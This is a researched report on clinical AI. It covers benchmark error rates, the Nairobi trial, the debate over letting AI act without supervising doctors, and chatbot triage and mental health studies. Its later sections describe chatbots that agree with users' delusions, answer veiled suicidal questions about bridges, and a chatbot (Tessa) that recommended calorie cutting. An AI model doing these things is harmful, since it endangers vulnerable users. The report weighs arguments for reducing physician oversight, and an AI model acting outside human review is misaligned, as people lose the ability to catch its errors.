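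The researchers tested 45 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma, and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The 20 most notable recent models and the four tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. The clinical tools did best, ahead of the leading general models of mid-2026. Every model did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice. Testing ended by June 2026, so the results do not cover models released since then.

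Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They are hard to catch because a clinician can question a wrong drug but may not notice that an otherwise good answer leaves out a test. Wrong recommendations can also be persuasive when they sound as careful as better ones. In one case, a woman had reacted severely to an infusion of a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse advice, which was to go ahead with protective medicines, a slower infusion and frequent checks.

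The benchmark probably overstates the number of omissions that matter. Its automated grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it, and many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues warn that the rates apply only to these selected cases and do not predict how often patients would be harmed.

The harm from a model's omissions also depends on the topic. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions from 0 (no harm) to 4. In one scenario about reducing the harm from a risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. But GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several other scenarios. A model's average score can therefore hide a topic on which it leaves out something vital.

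In a randomized study of 101 US physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans for the NOHARM cases. But the physicians left out many of the model's appropriate suggestions, much as the clinicians in Nairobi did.

### More autonomy where doctors are scarce

These studies support using AI Consult to advise clinicians. It costs about four US cents per patient, improves the notes and probably prevents some errors. The trial found no sign that it caused serious harm, but was too small to detect rare harms. Whether it makes patients healthier remains unknown.

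Some would let the software act alone because doctors are so scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Language models gave better answers than local clinicians, even in Kinyarwanda, where the models did slightly worse, and each response cost less than a five-hundredth as much. Another argument comes from the Nairobi trial, where clinicians ignored or only partly followed many good alerts and so lost some of the benefit that software acting alone would have kept.

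Without a clinician, the software would also act on its bad advice, including the 4% of red alerts that reviewers judged unsafe or inappropriate, unless something else stopped it. No one would be there to correct the mistakes it missed, and a third of the visits with a green signal for treatment had a treatment error. The trial compared clinicians who had the software with clinicians who didn't, so it did not test how patients would fare with the software alone.

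The fairness objection is that poorer patients would carry the risk while richer ones kept their doctors, and poorer patients are also the hardest to rescue after a mistake. Oversight may also be weak. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, a decision that is easier to defend for a tool that only advises than for one that acts without a doctor.

This objection is strong in Nairobi, where giving the model more autonomy would remove the judgment of a trained clinician who has examined the patient. It is weaker in a village with no other care, where patients already face the risk of going untreated. But someone still has to examine them, and the Kano study suggests that a model adds little when a health worker with limited training gives it the facts.

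A safer first step would be to let the software send a case to a doctor by phone or video, without needing permission, when a clinician leaves a serious red alert unresolved. This would be a small A3 action, and a mistaken referral would take only a few minutes of the doctor's time. But the rule would have to be narrow. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, and even after the coaching, a fifth of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, so referring all of them would mean at least 200 calls a day.

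## Does a supervising doctor make AI safer?

In the Nairobi trial, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the language model's red alerts, although reviewing physicians judged most of the alerts sound. As models improve, rejecting their advice does patients more harm. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla went further in the medical journal JAMA with *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that in the thinking parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. If they are right, a doctor who corrects the software would tend to make its results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

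### The case for leaving the doctor out

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, because people overrule good advice.
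4. For these five tasks, therefore, AI alone will probably come to give the best care, and keeping a doctor in the loop will make care worse.

The argument does not cover surgery, childbirth or other hands-on work. It also excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

Most of the support for the first step comes from simulations and written cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main examples. Physicians rated Google's AMIE system above human doctors in 159 simulated consultations. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. The essay also cites the Stanford insulin assistant as a success for AI, though fixed rules from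 medical guidelines set its doses.

In a comparison of 461 real cases at the Cedars-Sinai health system in Los Angeles, the AI's treatment recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* critiques what appears to be the same study. It notes that the study covered simple complaints in virtual urgent care, that the AI was too unsure to recommend anything in 21% of cases, and that the judges knew which answers came from the AI.

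Three of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company. His father, Vinod, invests in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's thesis plausible, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend (Prasad).

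These interests are a reason to check how the essay selects its evidence, though they don't make its argument wrong. The essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair objection, but the essay's most striking comparison of doctors with and without AI used GPT-4, which is also out of date.

### The arithmetic of correction

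The third step can sound paradoxical, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. A doctor reviews every answer, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns a share w of the right ones. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

As an illustration, take a doctor who corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers. For 1,000 cases, the invented numbers work out like this:

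| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong answers the doctor corrects | 40 | 12 |
| Right answers the doctor overturns | 27 | 29 |
| Wrong answers after review | 87 | 47 |
| Error rate after review | 8.7% | 4.7% |

The doctor corrects errors and overturns right answers at the same rates in both columns, but a better model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate e equals w / (w + c), about 7% here. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. At that accuracy, this doctor would do net harm by overturning more than about one in 2,500 correct answers.

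The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. With the better model, the doctor corrects 12 errors and introduces 29. Review would still be worthwhile if the errors it corrected were on average more than about 2.4 times as harmful as those it introduced. That could easily be true if the AI's rare mistakes included tenfold overdoses, which a doctor is likely to notice, and the doctor's mistakes were mostly minor.

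The values of c and w also vary with the task, the doctor's workload and how the software presents its answer. The arithmetic shows that review can do harm, but whether it does for a given task has to be measured.

### AI alone, doctors alone and both together

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, it found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people alone did better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The essay cites both, but its claim that doctors reduce accuracy is stronger than the clinical review supports, since the review suggests only that they don't improve it on average.

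Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for human-AI teams. This doesn't contradict the essay, because a team can do better than a doctor alone and still do worse than the software alone.

Some studies let us compare doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors with AI. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives earlier GPT-4 results on two small sets of written cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and sources and could change their answers.

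| | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Five management cases, GPT-4 (median score) | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Dermatology questions, Llama-4 Scout (share correct) | 71% | 83% | 88% |

Doctors with AI did not beat AI alone in any of these comparisons. The essay relies on the biggest gap, which comes from only six cases. When Brodeur and colleagues ran the newer o1-preview on the same cases, it scored about 19 points higher than the doctors who had used GPT-4, and even that difference could have been due to chance.

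The dermatology study is more informative because its counts give real values for the formula. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 answers (12.5%). The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those cases, so c was 34%. But they ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases that the AI had right, so w was 10%. Their final error rate was 17.4%. With those values, review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

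In 61 of the 67 lost cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's correct one. Most of the loss therefore came from too little trust in the AI. The essay predicts this, citing research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency, strongest among experts, to reject a program's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate.

Yet before the physicians saw the AI's answers, they had been right in 48 of the 92 cases it got wrong. Always choosing the better of the physician's first answer and the AI's would have left only 44 cases wrong, or 6%. These were multiple-choice questions, so the numbers may not carry over to a clinic, but how the two opinions are combined seems to matter a great deal.

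### OpenAI's o1 in the emergency department

The strongest evidence that AI alone can outperform doctors alone comes from the final version of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, which *Science* published in April 2026. It compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors on several sets of written cases and on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. For each patient, o1 and two experienced physicians listed possible diagnoses from the written record at three stages of care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them.

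At triage, when the record held the least information, o1 found the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians (epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026)). Its lead over the better physician was nine patients. In the earlier version of the study, with 79 cases, that lead shrank to about four percentage points by admission.

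No doctor reviewed o1's answers, so the study supports the first step of the essay's argument but does not test the third. The task was also narrower than emergency care. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that o1 offered second opinions rather than making decisions in real time. Wei Xing, also quoted there, adds that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English.

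A randomized trial by Everett and colleagues tested two forms of supervision, in which doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026).

### When the advice is wrong

A supervisor's main job is to catch errors, and automation bias makes this harder. In a trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, those offered the faulty recommendations scored 73.3%,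 compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT (NEJM Clinician).

The trial shows that bad advice can mislead doctors even after training, but it probably overstates the harm. The comparison group had correct advice in all six cases, so part of the gap between the groups comes from the benefit of correct advice, not the harm of bad advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

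A study of 27 radiologists has the same limitation, but its results are more dramatic. The radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

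Showing doctors the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Citations can make matters worse. In cases where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, but the danger is real, because a source can be about the right disease without supporting the AI's answer.

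The benefits of AI can outweigh automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 32 readings (0.6% of the total), but they improved more often than that.

Conditions in ordinary clinics may be worse than in these studies. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that a scholar named Price argues that rushed clinicians have little opportunity to oversee AI carefully, especially where money is short. If so, a health service that relies on human review would get the least protection in its poorest clinics.

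### Whether supervisors lose their skill

A doctor who relies heavily on software may become worse at checking it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI that highlights possible polyps, doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

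The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains why this might not be a loss of skill. The study was observational, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

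A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after AI was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but after its removal their adjusted detection rate was no better or worse than at the start.

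The trial's margin of error still allows for a drop of about five percentage points among experienced doctors, so it does not rule out an effect close to the one in the Polish study. Both studies also concern a visual skill, which might fade at a different rate from diagnostic reasoning.

If skills do fade, the case for supervision would weaken, because the reviewer would catch fewer errors. But removing doctors altogether would also become riskier. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a cyberattack or power cut takes the computers down, and those doctors will need regular practice.

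### How doctors have replied

The largest US medical organizations reject the essay's conclusion. The American College of Physicians says AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists doctors. In the same month as the essay, the AMA published a framework that keeps physicians central to care. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said physicians "have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

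According to the essay, Robert Wachter predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". If Emanuel is right instead, patients who paid extra for a doctor's supervision would get worse decisions. Trials could settle the disagreement.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, one of the best replies to the essay, the physician writes that decades of quality improvement work have shown that doing better on measurable steps does not necessarily make patients healthier. Most of the essay's evidence concerns such steps, including choosing tests and following guidelines. Ranji's example is the Nairobi trial, where the notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

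That trial did not test AI alone, so Emanuel could blame the clinicians for the disappointing result. But Ranji is still right that a higher score for AI alone would not necessarily mean fewer deaths or complications. Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinics. He blames this on a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment, which holds back the trials that would answer the question.

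Another objection is that the studies leave out much of what doctors do. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Arjun Manrai, a senior author of the Science study, notes that doctors also listen to patients and interpret X-rays and heart tracings. The physicians o1 beat had only the written record, so they lost some of their main advantages.

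A reader commenting on Prasad's post adds that somebody has already checked the facts in a written case, which leaves a supervising doctor little to correct. Real records contain mistakes and gaps, and a doctor who can question and examine the patient may be the only person able to find them. If so, studies of written cases underestimate c. This seems the most serious gap in the essay's evidence. AMIE did collect its own facts, but from simulated patients. The commenter's point doesn't support having doctors review answers on a screen without seeing the patient, since a reviewer with only the record lacks the same facts as the AI.

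The remaining objection is that someone must answer for harm. Physicians Practice notes that it is unsettled how a practice, a physician and a vendor would share the blame if an autonomous system made a wrong diagnosis. Emanuel agrees that this needs resolving before AI spreads widely, and he expects people to be less forgiving of deaths caused by machines than of deaths caused by humans.

Accountability is a strong reason to have a named party who investigates errors and compensates patients. That party can be the manufacturer, as with IDx-DR, so accountability is a weaker reason to make a doctor approve each decision.

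### Ways to make review work

One way to limit automation bias is to have the doctor commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The German breast screening study used a similar delay for its alerts. But answering first does not fully protect the doctor's judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing the AI's advice. Across 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct 29 misjudgments and abandon 38 correct judgments. In the dermatology study, where doctors also answered first, the larger problem was that they kept their wrong answers.

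Taking the final choice away from the doctor who gave the first answer may work better. A 2025 study in *PNAS* used a set method to combine diagnoses from clinicians and language models, and the combined diagnoses were more accurate than those from either group alone (UCSF's *Editor's Pick*). analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains that people and AI make different kinds of error, so each can make up for the other's. The study used only written cases. The method also needs a clinician's full attention on each case, so it would not save any work.

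Having the doctor review only the cases the AI is least certain about takes less of the doctor's time and can also reduce errors. Suppose the AI that is wrong in 3% of cases can identify the fifth it is least certain about. It is wrong in 10% of those and 1.25% of the rest. If the doctor from the earlier example reviews only the uncertain cases, the overall error rate falls to about 2.7%, whereas reviewing every case raised it to 4.7%.

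Selective review would miss a third of the AI's errors, because they would be among the high-confidence cases that no doctor sees. It therefore depends on a good measure of uncertainty, and language models are poor at detecting their own errors.

Other models may be able to provide that measure. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in its recommendations for three of them. One group was told ChatGPT's general accuracy and saw a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). But half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than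 a clinic would tolerate, and the warnings would probably help less if errors were rare.

With any design, a hospital can check whether its reviewers help by examining the cases where they overrule the AI. If errors are about equally serious, review reduces harm when the doctor is right in more than half of the cases where only the doctor or only the AI is right. In the invented example, the doctor is right in 40 of 67 such cases with the weaker model and 12 of 41 with the better one. In the dermatology study, physicians were right in 31 of 98 such cases.

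Hospitals can't tell from the override rate alone whether a doctor's review makes AI safer. A low rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention. To find out, someone who doesn't know which answer came from the doctor has to judge a sample of the disagreements, ideally using what later happened to the patient. The hospital could also give reviewers old cases with known AI errors to see how many they catch. Regulators who reduce physician review in stages, as Utah does for AI prescribing, could require these results before each reduction.

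## Chatbots that advise the public on symptoms and mental distress

A doctor who supervises AI has a chance to reject a wrong answer. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain can check the reply only against their own judgment, and they probably asked because they didn't trust that judgment.

A health chatbot formally belongs at A0 (informational support) on the A0 to A4 scale because it takes no action. This doesn't mean it is the safest kind of clinical AI, since the scale classifies software by what it may do and doesn't account for who is there to catch its mistakes. When the language model in Nairobi gives bad advice, a clinical officer who has seen the patient can ignore it. A chatbot advises the public directly, so a person who believes its advice to wait until Monday will act on it without a clinician checking it first.

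In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that can use a user's medical records. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It also says that physicians helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is a large part of triage.

Many people use chatbots for triage. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage advice, cites a survey by the health research group KFF in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned personal symptoms or conditions. Questions about symptoms and emotional health were more common in the evening, when most clinics are closed.

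By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A disclaimer may affect who is liable for a bad answer, but there is little reason to think it stops people from acting on that answer.

### The Oxford study of people using chatbots

The best evidence on what people do with the advice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

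Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

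People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying what might be wrong. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means that somewhat under half of the control group named one.

The conversations went wrong at two points. First, users left out information the chatbots needed. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms.

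Users then failed to pick the right suggestion. The chatbots named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant accepted an answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

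Choosing the right action matters more than naming the condition, and the models themselves were mediocre at it. Even a user who copied the model's answer every time would have chosen wrongly in 44% of cases. Better models should reduce that error, and a model that asks good questions could recover some of the information people leave out. It is less clear whether newer models would help people recognize the right suggestion. The participants were also not ill, and real fear might change how carefully people describe their symptoms.

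Developers could easily miss these problems, because the two tests that are easiest to run did not reveal them. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

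### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

Two days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describe 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms and history only and once with findings such as blood tests added. They ran each version in 16 variants that changed the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether the message included a friend's or relative's opinion of the symptoms. Half of the 960 responses concerned cases with a single right answer:

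| Right answer | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health told patients they could wait 24 to 48 hours. It also told 64.8% of patients who could have stayed at home that they should see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

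The 51.6% comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One asthma reply identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. There were no misses in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. Combining the two sets gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the chatbot fails real patients, because the researchers chose the cases. The more useful finding is that the chatbot did worst on emergencies that looked moderate at the time but were getting worse.

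Wording affected the advice in borderline cases. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the message included a friend's or relative's opinion, and in 3.3% when it did not. Just over half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the shifts that followed an opinion stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable.

Adding test results made a bigger difference. Among patients who could have stayed at home, it reduced unnecessary referrals from 95% to 34%, but it did not help with emergencies. Most people at home have no test results, so the 95% figure is closer to ordinary use. The study found no significant effect of race, but it could not rule out a gap of up to 14 percentage points between Black and white patients in how often urgency was missed.

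The team also tested a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. They wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and ran each in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions. For one man who had thought about a specific method, it appeared in all 16 variants when he described only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, even though a clinician would consider those who had to be at greater risk.

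Without the banner, the chatbot still advised that man to see a professional within 24 to 48 hours, one of two answers the doctors had accepted. But the banner gives people a way to reach someone immediately, and they cannot count on it if irrelevant details keep it from appearing.

### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that the chatbot is meant to ask follow-up questions, whereas the test required one recommendation from one message. The objection has some merit, because the researchers' prompt made the chatbot choose one of four letters even if it would normally have asked for more information.

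Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much this mattered. They ran the 60 basic cases, without the variations in race, sex and so on, through six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the results for the four emergency cases, meaning asthma and ketoacidosis with and without test results:

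| Patient's message | Form of the reply | Emergencies rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters only | 21% |

On the same four basic cases, ChatGPT Health had made one mistake.

The 50% is less alarming than it looks because every one of those replies told the patient to be seen the same day. The four-letter scale has no step between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the language models that graded the replies put same-day advice in the less urgent category. A doctor who checked a sample of the replies did not agree that the asthma case clearly needed the emergency department.

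About 60% of the free-text replies also made the advice conditional, such as telling a patient with possible ketoacidosis to check their ketones (acids that build up in the blood) and go to hospital if the level was high or they couldn't check. A nurse on the telephone might give the same advice, but would wait for the answer. With a chatbot, the plan works only if the patient does the check, understands the result and acts on it. The Oxford study gives reason to doubt that people will do this reliably.

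The 51.6% should therefore not be quoted as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT misses. But the retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, which was not among the six models tested, and the retest did not cover the crisis banner. The patient could not answer questions in either study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the patient's replies are scripted in advance, which would meet OpenAI's objection without using simulated patients.

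OpenAI has since reported better results in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), in which a panel of physicians compared models' replies with those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. Across 3,500 replies, GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than the physicians did. This is good evidence that the replies have improved, but the panel judged only the text, not what people did after reading it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the best answers, but all three models rated some cases as less urgent than they were.

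*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with a tool patients already use, the NHS 111 online symptom checker, which follows fixed rules. Given the same cases, the two chatbots recognized all five emergencies, while NHS 111 missed one, a sudden form of glaucoma. Five cases are too few to rank the systems. NHS 111 did offer the patient it misjudged a call with a nurse, who could have corrected the mistake.

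### Tessa and Therabot

Mental health chatbots have less to measure than symptom checkers, because no blood test can detect despair. The conversation is also the treatment, so a bad reply can itself do harm.

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, originally gave replies that researchers had written in advance. A randomized trial of this version in about 700 women found that it reduced their concerns about weight and shape. The company that hosted Tessa later added generative AI, which let it write its own replies, so the trial's results no longer applied. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, the US charity that offered Tessa, withdrew it after users reported that it had recommended cutting calories and losing weight, which can make an eating disorder worse. The charity was also closing its staffed helpline at about the same time. The FDA's condition on software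 changes to IDx-DR guards against this kind of untested change.

The chatbot Therabot used generative AI from the start. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it.

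That is a worthwhile improvement, but people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make any treatment look better. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist or with an ordinary chatbot that was simply pleasant to talk to.

Staff also monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had said, such as medical advice it should not have given. They therefore intervened 28 times for 106 people in four weeks. At the same rate, a service with a million such users would need more than 9,000 interventions a day, and staff would also have to read the messages. The trial supports Therabot with staff monitoring, but provides little evidence about how safe it would be unmonitored.

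Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, caution that evidence on long-term effects is limited and that many studies of such systems last only weeks. They expect treatment that involves a human therapist to remain better on average for the foreseeable future. But many people have no therapist. They cite a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine in which 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist and 2.8% had used a language model for psychological support.

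### Agreeing with delusions and missing suicidal intent

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Such agreement can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. If a person believes their neighbours are spying on them, a therapist would acknowledge the fear without confirming the belief. A chatbot that agrees can supply new reasons to believe it at any hour.

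*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion grew over 12 messages. The models went along with the delusion more often than they challenged it. They suggested help or otherwise intervened in only about a third of the turns that called for it, and never did so in 51 of the 128 conversations. They did worse when the user hinted at the delusion instead of stating it. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but the method is better suited to delusions than single-message tests are, because a delusion can build up gradually.

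Chatbots can also miss hints of suicidal intent. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues tested chatbots with messages in which someone mentioned losing their job and then asked about tall bridges. Some chatbots expressed sympathy and answered the question. Each part of the message is harmless on its own, so a filter that looks for alarming words would not catch it.

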